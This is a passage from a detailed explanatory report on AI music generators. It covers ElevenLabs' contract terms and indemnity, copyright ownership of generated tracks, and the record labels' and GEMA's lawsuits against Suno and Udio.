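European businesses get nearly the same deal as American ones. The newest known European terms, dated 4 August 2025, require businesses to indemnify ElevenLabs, disclaim any warranty of non-infringement and apply the same liability cap. New York law governs the contract. These terms are slightly harsher than ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024), which required businesses to indemnify it for their use of the service only when that use broke the terms or the law. The 2025 version covers any use. The change may matter little, since both versions also make businesses responsible for claims about their content.

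Consumers are better protected because the indemnity, the disclaimer and the cap do not apply to them, and ElevenLabs accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses it causes by breaking the contract. But it treats any loss connected with a person's trade or profession as a business loss, and the cap applies to those. The consumer rules would therefore probably not protect a freelance video editor in Berlin who uses a track for a client.

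### The indemnity for Enterprise customers

ElevenLabs offers some customers an indemnity. Its *ElevenCreative Terms* (2026), which replaced its Studio Terms, mention "ElevenLabs’ indemnity for third-party intellectual property infringement" and list what it does not cover. The indemnity itself is not in those terms, the Music Terms or the general terms for customers outside Europe. It is presumably in the contracts ElevenLabs negotiates with Enterprise customers, and its wording does not appear to be public. A company on the Business plan can therefore pay almost $12,000 a year without getting the indemnity.

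The published exclusions from ElevenLabs' indemnity include AI models from other companies and anything those models generate. Suppose an agency uses ElevenCreative to combine a Music v2 track with video from another developer's model. The indemnity would not cover a claim about the video. It might cover a claim about the music, because v2 is ElevenLabs' own model, but nothing public confirms that music is included.

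Adobe is more open about what it covers. Under terms for its Experience Cloud marketing software, Adobe (2025) indemnifies customers against claims, arising during the licence term, that unmodified output from listed AI features infringes someone's intellectual property. For Firefly, its family of image and media generators, Adobe's *Eligible Firefly Features (1)* (2025) lists each covered feature and the date cover began. Text to Image, for example, has been eligible since 16 August 2023. The list applies only to customers whose contracts link to it.

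The word "unmodified" would be a serious limit in a music contract, because advertisers nearly always trim a track, fade it out or put a voice over it. If ElevenLabs' indemnity has a similar condition, it should specify which edits are allowed.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced an indemnity in late 2023. According to the law firm Proskauer, it covers claims that output from authorised use infringes a patent, trade secret, trademark or copyright. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others had already made similar promises. Proskauer noted that all of these promises have exceptions and generally exclude users of free versions. ElevenLabs' standard terms offer no such protection even to paying self-serve customers.

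The Music Terms apply to Enterprise plans too, and under them the customer promises not to violate anyone's rights. An infringing track breaks that promise, and ElevenLabs might use this as a reason not to pay under the indemnity. An Enterprise customer's contract should therefore state that the indemnity takes priority over the Music Terms.

Before signing, the customer should also ask whether the indemnity has a cap, whether it covers both the composition and the recording, and whether it continues after the subscription ends. The indemnity should mention imitated voices separately, because a claim like Midler's may not count as "intellectual property infringement". If ElevenLabs will not cover music output in the indemnity, an Enterprise contract may give the bakery the right to advertise on television but still leave it to pay for any infringement.

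## Does the customer own the track?

A customer owns a generated track only as far as the law recognises a copyright in it. In the United States, a track made entirely from a text prompt probably has none. Without copyright, a bakery could use its generated jingle but could not stop a rival from copying it.

ElevenLabs gives up its claim to the output, but that cannot create a copyright where none exists. ElevenLabs also has a licence to use customers' tracks and can sublicense them to others, so even a customer who owns a copyright can't promise a buyer that nobody else has rights in the track.

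### How much must a person contribute under US law?

US copyright protects only human authorship. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this rule by trying to register an image he described as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm". The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023. An appeals court agreed in 2025, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (New York State Bar Association, *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

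Thaler had claimed no creative role in the image, so the appeals court did not decide how much a person has to contribute, as Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler as to When an AI-Generated Work* points out. That question matters to ElevenLabs' customers because they contribute at least a prompt.

The most detailed official answer is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025. The report does not bind the courts, but the Office follows it when deciding what to register. The Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not make a user the author. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the AI system largely determines how they are expressed.

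To illustrate this, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini supplied them. The picture lacked the detailed wood the Office had requested and included a human hand it had not asked for. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat. A prompt for cheerful accordion music leaves even more unspecified, including the whole melody.

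Some people told the US Copyright Office that a user who keeps revising a prompt is like a painter who keeps adding paint until the picture looks right. The Office replied that revising a prompt is more like rolling the dice again, because it gives the user more results to choose from without more control over how the system makes them. Jackson Pollock, by contrast, could not predict where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and layers and made the movements himself. The Office accepted that future tools might give users enough control to change its conclusion.

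A court in Colorado is considering a harder case than Thaler's. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a prize-winning image with Midjourney, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. Allen compares the software to a camera. In January 2026, the Office asked the court to uphold its refusal to register the image, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026). The case was still undecided in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and the court seems not to have ruled by mid-November.

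If Allen wins, a customer who spends days refining a track in v2 may have a claim to it, but a jingle from one short prompt would probably still have no author. The Beijing Internet Court has already been more generous than the US Copyright Office. In 2023, it recognised copyright in an image whose maker had used over 150 prompts and then made adjustments, though that ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

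### The British exception

The United Kingdom has protected computer-generated works with no human author since 1988. Section 9(3) of its copyright act, quoted in Solicitors Journal's *AI and copyright law face uncertain future*, treats the author as the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for the work's creation. With generative AI, that will usually be the person who enters the prompt, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. A baker in Leeds who generates a jingle from one prompt might therefore own the composition for 50 years after making it.

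The baker's claim is not certain. ElevenLabs could argue that it made the necessary arrangements by building the model, although its terms give up any such claim against the customer. UK law also requires a musical work to be original, which is hard to reconcile with having no human author.

This protection may not last. In March 2026, the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* proposed removing it for wholly computer-generated works and keeping copyright for works made with AI assistance. The government had found no evidence that the rule was still valuable, and most people who answered its question about the rule wanted to end it. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) describes removal as likely but deferred while the government monitors the rule. The rule appears to still be in force in December 2026.

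A British customer might still have some rights if section 9(3) were removed. UK law gives sound recordings a separate copyright, which usually belongs to the producer and does not depend on an original composition. The baker might therefore be able to stop someone from copying the audio file, but not from making a new recording of the same tune.

### Three versions of the jingle

Suppose an American baker makes three versions of the jingle, each with more human work than the last. The results below follow the Copyright Office's approach, which a court could reject.

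A baker who asks for thirty seconds of cheerful accordion music and uses the first result owns no copyright in the composition or the recording, because neither has a human author. Generating twenty versions and picking the best does not change this, because the U.S. Copyright Office does not regard choosing a single output as authorship.

The baker writes two verses about croissants, and v2 sets them to music and generates a voice to sing them. The baker owns the copyright in the verses, which remain recognisable in the track, and could sue a rival that copied the whole recording, including the words. But that copyright would not stop the rival from using the melody with different words. A very short lyric may have no protection, since US copyright does not cover names and slogans.

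Combining words and music does not solve this problem. Copyright can protect a creative selection and arrangement of material, including AI-generated material. However, the U.S. Copyright Office generally considers two or three elements too few, and it cites a passage from the law's legislative history that gives words and music as an example of too few.

A melody that the baker wrote and uploaded could have the same protection as the lyrics if it is still recognisable in the output. The Office registered an image based on an artist's own drawing of a face and roses because the drawing's outlines were clearly visible in the result. It refused to register an image that an AI system made by applying van Gogh's style to a photograph, partly because the output did not clearly show the photograph. An upload that influences only the mood of a track would probably not give the baker a copyright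 in the output.

**Edited and partly re-recorded.** The baker generates the jingle in sections, rearranges them, and hires an accordionist to replace the generated accordion. Regenerating a section with a new prompt is still prompting, but the Office accepts that tools for editing individual parts can give users control over the selection and placement of creative elements. It judges the result case by case. A long song assembled from many sections therefore has a better chance of copyright protection than a thirty-second jingle with three.

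The accordionist's performance is human work, so the recording of it can have its own copyright. If the accordionist plays the generated melody note for note, that melody remains unprotected, and a rival can hire another accordionist to play it. If the accordionist writes a new melody, copyright can protect that too. The bakery should get a written transfer of rights, because under US law a freelance musician may otherwise own these contributions.

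Owners of US works generally have to apply for registration before they can sue for infringement. The bakery would have to limit its application to the human contributions, such as the lyrics in the second version or the accordion performance in the third. Dated drafts, project files and the accordionist's original recording would help show which parts people made. The bakery could lose its registration if it knowingly hid the generated parts.

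### Can a brand have an exclusive jingle?

ElevenLabs warns in its general terms that two customers "may receive the same or similar Output". Neither customer has any right to the other's version. Its older music terms had a blunter warning that included "identical" output. Such clauses are not unusual, and Adobe (2023) had a similar one in its generative AI terms.

Even the same prompt can produce different results, so AI Musicpreneur overstates the risk when it claims that two people with similar prompts would get identical tracks. A similar melody is more likely than an identical recording, but ElevenLabs has not published how often either happens.

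Another customer might generate a jingle similar to a brand's by chance, or someone might deliberately copy it. Copyright can help only against copying, because independent creation is a complete defence. A human composer could not guarantee that nobody else would write a similar tune either, but a human-written melody would at least give the brand a copyright to enforce against anyone who copied it.

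A brand that wants exclusivity should hire someone to write the melody and use v2 for drafts or accompaniment. It could also try to register the jingle as a trademark if customers have come to associate the sound with the business. Trademark law does not require a human author, but it mainly prevents uses that would confuse customers about who is selling something, so it would not stop every use of the tune in an unrelated video.

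An Enterprise customer could ask ElevenLabs to give up its right to reuse or sublicense the jingle. ElevenLabs could realistically agree to that, but it would be harder for the company to promise that the model will never generate anything similar for someone else.

A standard contract may require an advertising agency to transfer the copyright in an original jingle and guarantee that the client will be the only owner. If the jingle was generated from one prompt, there may be no copyright to transfer. The agency should disclose the use of AI and promise only what it can deliver, such as not giving the same file to another client.

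### Distribution, Content ID and AI labels

A musician can release a track on streaming services without owning a copyright in it, if the ElevenLabs plan, the distributor and the service all allow it. Some distributors are selective. Believe, for example, refuses tracks from certain AI services. The musician should read the distributor's declaration carefully, because they can more easily say truthfully "I have permission to distribute this recording" than "I own all rights in this recording".

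YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with reference recordings from rights holders, who can block matching videos or collect the advertising income from them. YouTube requires exclusive rights to the reference material, not just permission to use it, and a US customer with a wholly generated track probably does not have those rights. Distributors often offer Content ID as an optional extra, so a musician could make a false claim by ticking a box. The system might then flag videos by another customer who has a very similar track.

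Royalties for the composition can also depend on whether a person helped write it. ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN, which collect performance royalties for songwriters and publishers in North America, announced in October 2025 that they would register partly AI-generated compositions but not wholly generated ones. The version with the baker's lyrics could therefore be registered, but the one-prompt version could not.

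Customers also have to disclose their use of AI wherever a platform requires it. The ElevenLabs Music Terms make them responsible for any labels, tags or metadata. ElevenLabs may mark a track as AI-generated, but it does not guarantee a watermark, and its marking does not fulfil the customer's duty to disclose.

Streaming platforms disclose AI use in different ways. Deezer began labelling albums with AI-generated tracks in June 2025, using its own detection software. In September 2025, Spotify announced support for an industry standard that lets artists credit AI separately for vocals, instruments and post-production. Under that standard, the musician could credit AI for the accompaniment and a person for the accordion. An accurate label may alert a rival that parts of the track have no copyright, but hiding the use of AI could breach the platform's rules.

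### Selling a track nobody owns

The title of The Decoder's article, *Elevenlabs now lets you sell AI music you don't own*, sums up an objection to ElevenLabs' Music Marketplace, which opened in March 2026. Sellers can still sell such music because buyers pay for access to the file and a contractual licence, and a seller can provide both without owning a copyright. But someone who copies a track that has no copyright protection from a buyer's advertisement has not agreed to the Marketplace's rules.

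Under the ElevenLabs Marketplace terms of February 2026, the company sets the price of a seller's track and can change the payout formula. At the starting share of 25%, a seller would earn $5 on a $20 track, before any fees and taxes. Sellers also give up all other royalties from ElevenLabs and buyers for the use of the track. A songwriter who wrote the lyrics gives up more than someone who typed a single prompt, because the songwriter has a copyright that could otherwise earn royalties.

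A seller can remove a track at any time, but earlier buyers keep their licences. If the bakery sold licences to its jingle in June and wanted exclusive use in September, it could stop new sales but could not revoke the licences it had already sold.

The Marketplace is just as unsuitable for a buyer who wants an exclusive jingle. The licence is non-exclusive, so a competitor can license the same track, and under the ElevenLabs guide, buyers may not claim ownership. A remix stays under the original licence no matter how much the buyer changes the track.

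It is also unclear how long a buyer's licence lasts. ElevenLabs promises in the guide that buyers can keep using purchased music after their subscription ends, but the February terms grant the licence only for as long as the buyer is "permitted to use the Music Marketplace". The licence may therefore continue after a subscription is cancelled, but an account ban could end it. A business planning a long campaign should ask ElevenLabs to confirm in writing that its licence would continue in both cases.

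## What are the record labels' lawsuits against Suno and Udio about?

The record labels accuse Suno and Udio of training their music generators on recordings they had no licence to copy. Both companies admit taking audio from YouTube for training, but argue that US law allows this as fair use. As of early December 2026, no US court seems to have ruled on that argument for a music generator. Warner has settled with both companies. Universal has settled with Udio but is still suing Suno, and Sony is suing both. In Germany, a Munich court ruled largely against Suno in July 2026.

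### The complaints of June 2024

On 24 June 2024, companies belonging to Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio's developer, Uncharted Labs, in New York, as announced in RIAA's *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services* (2024). According to Justia's *Record Companies File Lawsuits Against AI Music Generators*, each complaint made one claim for recordings made before 1972 and another for later recordings, since US law treats the two groups separately.

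These suits concern copyright in recordings, not compositions. Copyright in a recording does not cover imitations, so the labels accused Suno and Udio of copying the recordings during training and used tracks the two services generated as evidence of that copying.

The labels did not know what was in the training sets, so they needed indirect evidence. They asked Udio for a list in April 2024, and Udio refused. UMG Recordings' *Proposed Second Amended Complaint* (2026) describes how they wrote prompts that each targeted a particular recording by its subject, genre, artist, instruments and vocal style. One Suno track closely resembled the lyrics and style of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* lists other songs the services imitated, including "American Idiot" and "All I Want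 for Christmas Is You".

Some Suno tracks also contained recognisable producer tags, the short vocal signatures that hip-hop producers put on their recordings. The tags are particularly good evidence of what was in the training set, because a model that had never processed a producer's recordings would be very unlikely to generate that producer's tag. The imitations of existing songs are also good evidence of what the models were trained on. But the labels found these imitations by trial and error with carefully aimed prompts, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer would get a near-copy.

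The labels also quoted an early Suno investor, who said he probably would not have invested if the company had started out with label deals and that he saw the risk of lawsuits as necessary, according to the ABA Journal. They quoted David Ding, then Udio's chief executive, as saying that Udio trained on "good music" obtained from the internet.

### What the companies admitted

Udio first defended itself publicly by saying that its model learns musical ideas that nobody owns, and that the company had no interest in reproducing its training music. The RIAA called this a "startling admission", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Major record labels sue AI companies for allegedly stealing copyrighted music* (2024).

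In court, both companies admitted more about how they trained their models. Suno said in 2024 that it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, which presumably included the labels', according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Udio made much the same admission. Neither company would identify the recordings, but the lawsuits let the labels check which ones were used.

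Some of the labels suing Udio have had access to its source code and training data since March 2025, in secured rooms at its lawyers' office. Sony Music Entertainment's *Complaint* (2026) says the labels made a fingerprint of each audio file in the training set, which the company Audible Magic compared with its database of fingerprints from known recordings. Sony says it found hundreds of thousands of matches. Universal and Sony used the same method in the Suno case and say they found millions. A fingerprint match is much stronger evidence than a track that sounds familiar, but Udio and Suno have not accepted these results.

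### The claim about YouTube

The labels later added a claim about how the companies obtained the recordings. YouTube lets people stream music but generally does not let them keep an unrestricted copy. It hides the address of each media file behind a regularly changing code known as the rolling cipher. "Stream ripping" tools get around the code and save the file.

Udio admitted in April 2026 that it got some of its training data with one such tool, YT-DLP, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Judge vacates order that sealed Udio’s ‘confidential’ data*. Suno has admitted using the same tool on YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Both companies deny that this was illegal.

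The dispute depends on a distinction in section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans circumventing a measure that controls *access* to a work but not one that only prevents *copying*. Udio argues that the rolling cipher only prevents copying, since anyone can watch the videos. The labels reply that the public has access to the stream but not to the underlying file.

On 15 April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony's claim against Udio proceed but did not decide who was right. He said the question needed more facts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio admits to scraping YouTube audio for AI training*. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026) also covers the order.

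Sony argues that fair use is no defence to this claim. If Sony is right, the companies could win on training and still owe damages of up to $2,500 for each act of ripping a recording. If Udio ripped each of the 30,117 recordings in Sony's newer suit once, the maximum would be about $75 million.

### Is training a music generator fair use?

Judges decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors that the Copyright Act lists. The closest US precedents concern books. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on language models within days of each other:

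- **Bartz v. Anthropic.** Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for about $3,000 per book, covering roughly 482,000 books, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026).
- **Kadrey v. Meta.** Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence that its model harmed their market. But he thought that developers would lose many such cases if authors brought better evidence.

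Neither ruling binds the judges in the music cases, nor does the U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training, which concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. Venable's *From Litigation to Deals* (2026) highlights two of the report's points: that works used for training are creative expression and not merely "data", and that voluntary licensing is already developing in music.

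**Purpose and character of the use.** A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not substitute for the original. Suno and Udio describe their copying as a technical process, never seen by the public, that produces a new, non-infringing product. Besides Bartz, they can cite older cases in which courts let software companies copy a program to learn how it worked.

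The labels reply that the companies copied music to make competing music for the same listeners. Sony quotes Ding's aim of making music "indistinguishable" from that of professional producers. This argument is stronger than it was for books, because a music generator only makes music, while a chatbot has many uses besides writing novels. The Copyright Office found it hard to see training on recordings as transformative when the model generates similar recordings.

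**Nature of the work.** Copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones, and recorded songs are highly creative. Suno and Udio can reply that they wanted only the patterns behind the songs, which nobody owns. This factor probably favours the labels, but it also favoured the authors in both book cases, and the developers still won on training.

Suno and Udio copied whole recordings, which normally counts against fair use. Their best argument is that a model needs whole songs to learn how music works, and that courts should focus on how much of each song reaches the public. Both judges in the book cases accepted similar reasoning. But the authors in those cases had not shown that the models gave users substantial copies of their books, whereas the labels have examples of close imitations.

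The **effect on the market** is often the factor judges give the most weight. The labels describe two main kinds of harm, one of which is lost licence fees. Udio now has licences from Universal, Warner, Merlin, Kobalt and Believe, so Sony argues that a company cannot pay for training music and also claim that no market for it exists. ElevenLabs' licences support the same argument.

The companies' best reply is that the argument is circular, because nobody loses a fee unless the law required one. Both judges in the book cases rejected claims of lost training fees for similar reasons. But in New York, Sony can rely on a 1994 federal appeals court ruling, American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, which held that copying is less fair when there is a ready way to pay for it. That ruling binds judges in New York but not in California or Massachusetts.

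The other harm is dilution, in which large numbers of generated tracks take listeners and income from human recordings, even if no single track copies anything. Chhabria accepted this theory in principle, but Alsup did not. Universal and Sony cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads in July 2026. Upload counts don't measure listening, though, and many generated tracks may have almost no audience. Udio argues that Sony has suffered "no provable injury". Suno and Udio can also argue that the law deliberately lets people imitate recordings, so competition from imitations is not a harm that copyright should prevent.

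The labels seem to have a stronger case than the authors did, mainly because the generated music competes directly with the music used to train the models. But the outcome is far from certain. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the ABA Journal in 2024 that generative AI companies had plausible fair use defences.

A ruling may come first in a California case over song lyrics, where music publishers are suing Anthropic for training its language model, Claude, on them. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" at a later hearing. She does not appear to have ruled yet.

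### The Munich rulings

European courts have moved faster. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA, the German collecting society, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Thyagarajan, the court held that ChatGPT's models had memorised the lyrics and that users were not liable for copies produced by simple prompts. OpenAI has appealed.

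The same chamber then heard GEMA's case against Suno, filed in January 2025, and ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The court postponed its judgment from 12 June to 31 July 2026, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*.

The case concerned the music, but not the lyrics, of six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". GEMA gave Suno only the original lyrics, title and style of each song, and got back recognisable versions of the music. SKW Schwarz reports that this took between four and 176 prompts per song. In *KI-Urteil* (2026), the German music site laut.de reports that Suno conceded using "Forever Young" during development.

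The court found four infringements, which The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists:

- copying the songs for training in the United States
- storing them in the model in Germany, through memorisation
- offering that model to the public
- reproducing the songs in the output and making them public

The second finding is the most far-reaching. According to CMS, Suno argued that its outputs came mainly from GEMA's prompts. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* explains that the court replied that Suno had chosen the training songs and built the model, and that the prompts were too simple to determine the music. The court compared the model to an MP3, which also stores a song in altered form. It held that the model contained copies of the songs because it could reproduce them, even though one song took as many as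 176 attempts. A developer can therefore infringe copyright in Germany even if its model rarely reproduces songs.

The court also applied US law to the training in America and found that all four fair use factors counted against Suno. It relied heavily on how closely the outputs matched the originals, and treated the stream ripping as a sign of bad faith. US judges do not have to follow a German court's view of American law, and may read the same cases differently. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, only collecting societies can use the German rule that let GEMA bring its American claims in Munich. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls the decision the first European ruling to find German copyright liability for training done entirely outside the EU.

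The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training and to stop offering a model in Germany that contains them. The penalty for each breach is 250,000 euros, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Suno must also disclose how it has used the songs since July 2023 and is liable for damages, though the court has not set an amount. The judgment was not yet final in mid-August.

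Other European courts may disagree. The UK High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. The court did not decide whether training in the UK would infringe, according to Macfarlanes' *SpotifAI*. Koda, GEMA's Danish counterpart, announced its own suit against Suno in November 2025.

A training licence may therefore not be enough in Germany. If v2 had memorised a song, ElevenLabs would also need permission to keep that copy in the model and to deliver it to customers. Whether its contracts with licensors cover this is not public.

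### Which cases continue?

The table shows the last known state of the main cases.

| Who sued | Defendant | What the case covers | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Udio | Recordings | Settled in October 2025 |
| Warner | Udio | Recordings | Settled in November 2025 |
| Warner | Suno | Recordings | Settled in late 2025 |
| Sony, first suit | Udio | 333 recordings | Continuing; Udio must hand over a sample of user logs by 18 December 2026 |
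| Sony, second suit (July 2026) | Udio | 30,117 recordings | Continuing; Udio filed its answer in August |
| Universal and Sony, first suit | Suno | 560 recordings | Continuing; motions that could decide the case are due by 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony, second suit (September 2026) | Suno | 60,202 recordings | Suno asked for a pause in October; outcome unknown |
| GEMA | Suno | Six compositions | GEMA largely won in July 2026; not final in August |
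| GEMA | OpenAI | Nine song lyrics | GEMA largely won in November 2025; under appeal |

The labels filed the second suits because the judges would not let them expand the first ones. Hellerstein objected that adding more than 30,000 recordings so late would require much more work and cause new disputes, according to MLex's *US judge rejects Sony's request to expand AI copyright case against Udio* (2026). In Massachusetts, Judge Dennis Saylor refused a similar request in August and suggested filing a separate case.

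A fair use decision in the Suno case is unlikely before the second half of 2027. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) still expected a ruling that summer, but Saylor has since set the later schedule, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The Udio case has no date for its next court conference.

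The second suits greatly increase what the companies could owe. Sony is asking Udio for up to $150,000 per recording, the legal maximum. Udio argues that any infringement was innocent and should cost as little as $200 per recording, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was ‘quintessential fair use’*. The table below applies both figures, and the $3,000 per book from the Anthropic settlement, to all four suits.

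| Suit | At $200 each | At $3,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udio, first (333) | $66,600 | $1.0 million | $50 million |
| Udio, second (30,117) | $6.0 million | $90 million | $4.5 billion |
| Suno, first (560) | $112,000 | $1.7 million | $84 million |
| Suno, second (60,202) | $12.0 million | $181 million | $9.0 billion |

Courts rarely award the maximum damages for so many works, but the size of the possible awards helps explain why both companies have been willing to sign licences. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026, well below the maximum damages in the second Suno suit.

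Universal's and Warner's settlements with Udio include licences, but they set no precedent and bind only the companies that signed them, not Sony. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Universal and Warner over the settlement money, Tech Times reports.

Licensing has not ended Suno's dispute with Universal and Sony either. Suno trained its v6 models, released in September 2026, on licensed Warner music and data from its users, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*. It also used technical lessons and user preferences from its earlier models. Universal and Sony argue that Suno thereby trained indirectly on unlicensed music, Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. Retraining on licensed music may therefore not protect a company that reuses anything from an older model trained on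 unlicensed music.

### Publishers and independent musicians

Suno also faces a growing number of suits over compositions. The publisher Round Hill Music sued in August 2026. Its suit and a related one by Gerencia 360 Music originally named Bright Data, a web-scraping company, as well as Suno. PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026) reports that Suno has been the only defendant in both since October. Another publisher, Reservoir, sued Suno on 21 October over 1,050 compositions, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026). In November, owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music also sued, according to Chen's *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (2026).

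These cases could be harder for Suno in one respect, because publishers can also bring claims over outputs that imitate their songs. Licences from labels would not settle those claims.

Independent musicians are suing Udio in New York. In May 2026, Judge Hellerstein let them pursue a claim that Udio had circumvented access controls on YouTube and Spotify. He dismissed two other claims, one under a state consumer law and one over the right to make adaptations, though the musicians may try again with the adaptation claim, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026).

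The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians have also proposed a class action accusing Suno of exploiting the attributes that identify them as artists, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Suno says their claims have no merit.

### Has anyone sued ElevenLabs over music?

ElevenLabs is not a defendant in any of the suits described above. Its known legal disputes concern voices: the voice actors' suit, which it has settled, and the class action by journalists and voice workers.

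PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up* describes ElevenLabs' licensing as a direct response to the lawsuits against its competitors. ElevenLabs' licences will be a bigger advantage if the labels win, because competitors might have to pay for past training as well as new licences. If Suno and Udio win, a developer might not need such licences in the United States but could still need them in Germany.

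### What the suits mean for customers

The suits described here are against the developers, not the people who used their services. Sony's newer complaint against Udio also lists ten unnamed defendants but describes them as people who helped copy or collect the training recordings, which does not fit an ordinary customer.

Suppose the bakery made its jingle with Udio in 2025. If Udio illegally copied Sony's recordings to train its model, the bakery did not make those copies. Sony is seeking damages from Udio and an order against further infringement, but has not specifically asked the court to withdraw customers' tracks, so a win for Sony would probably not make the jingle illegal. The bakery could still face a separate claim if the jingle itself copied someone's song.

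Macfarlanes suggests that the choice of defendants may mean developers are more likely than users to be liable for infringing tracks, but notes that courts have yet to decide this. The choice is weak evidence, because rights holders have an obvious reason to sue the company that copied millions of songs before suing a business that used a generated track. The Munich court's finding against Suno is stronger evidence, but it concerned Suno's own conduct and does not establish that a customer could safely broadcast a copy of "Daddy Cool" in an advertisement.

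The suits may still affect users' privacy. On 1 December 2026, a judge ordered Udio to give Sony a sample of its prompt and output logs, which a neutral statistician is helping to make representative. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) found nothing in the order or the related letter about whose prompts the sample includes or whether users' names are attached. Sony has a reason to want the logs. It quotes Udio's current chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, as saying that more than 90% of users ask for the style of a favourite artist or song.

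Customers may also lose access to the model they used. A court could order a company to stop offering it, as the Munich court did in Germany, or the company could replace it after signing licences. Suno announced that it would retire its older models when it launched v6. A bakery that wants a longer version of last year's jingle may then have to make it with a different model. For this reason, it is worth saving the finished track and any separate parts as soon as they are ready.

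## How do ElevenLabs' licences and user rights compare with its competitors' today?

In May 2026, ElevenLabs differed from its two best-known competitors, Suno and Udio, by advertising a model trained only on licensed music. Suno and Udio had trained on recordings without their owners' permission, and Udio no longer let users download their tracks. By September, the difference in licensing had narrowed. Suno had new models trained on recordings licensed by Warner, while ElevenLabs' only agreement with a major label, Universal, does not cover Music v2. ElevenLabs still has the better legal record, since nobody appears to have sued it over music, but Suno now offers small businesses a cheaper and possibly broader right to use the tracks they generate.

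### What is new in Suno v6?

Suno released v6 on 9 September 2026 and retired its earlier models. It had agreed in its settlement with Warner to shut down its original model and build a licensed one with the labels, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Paying subscribers get v6 and a less predictable version called v6-wild, and everyone can use the smaller v6-mini.

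Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) quotes Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, as saying the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch". Brody said the training data differed from that of the older models and included nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno combined licensed music with data from its users. Warner chose which of its music to provide.

BMG and Believe, the other two named partners, may have contributed little at first. Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, describes the models as "developed with our industry partners, including Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe". MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* counts recordings from BMG, a German company that owns both recordings and compositions, among the training data. But Axios reported at launch that Suno was only then adding music from BMG and Believe.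 Shulman's wording, like a similar sentence that ElevenLabs later put in its own launch post, credits business partners without specifying what the model learned from.

Warner's licence also may not cover every composition in the recordings it supplied, since some writers will have other publishers. Kobalt's deal with ElevenLabs excluded such songs unless fully cleared, but Suno does not appear to have published a comparable rule for v6.

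Suno shares an undisclosed percentage of its revenue with its partners, who decide how to divide the money among their artists and songwriters. Warner's chief executive wrote, according to Axios, that Warner's artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers.

### What carried over from the older models?

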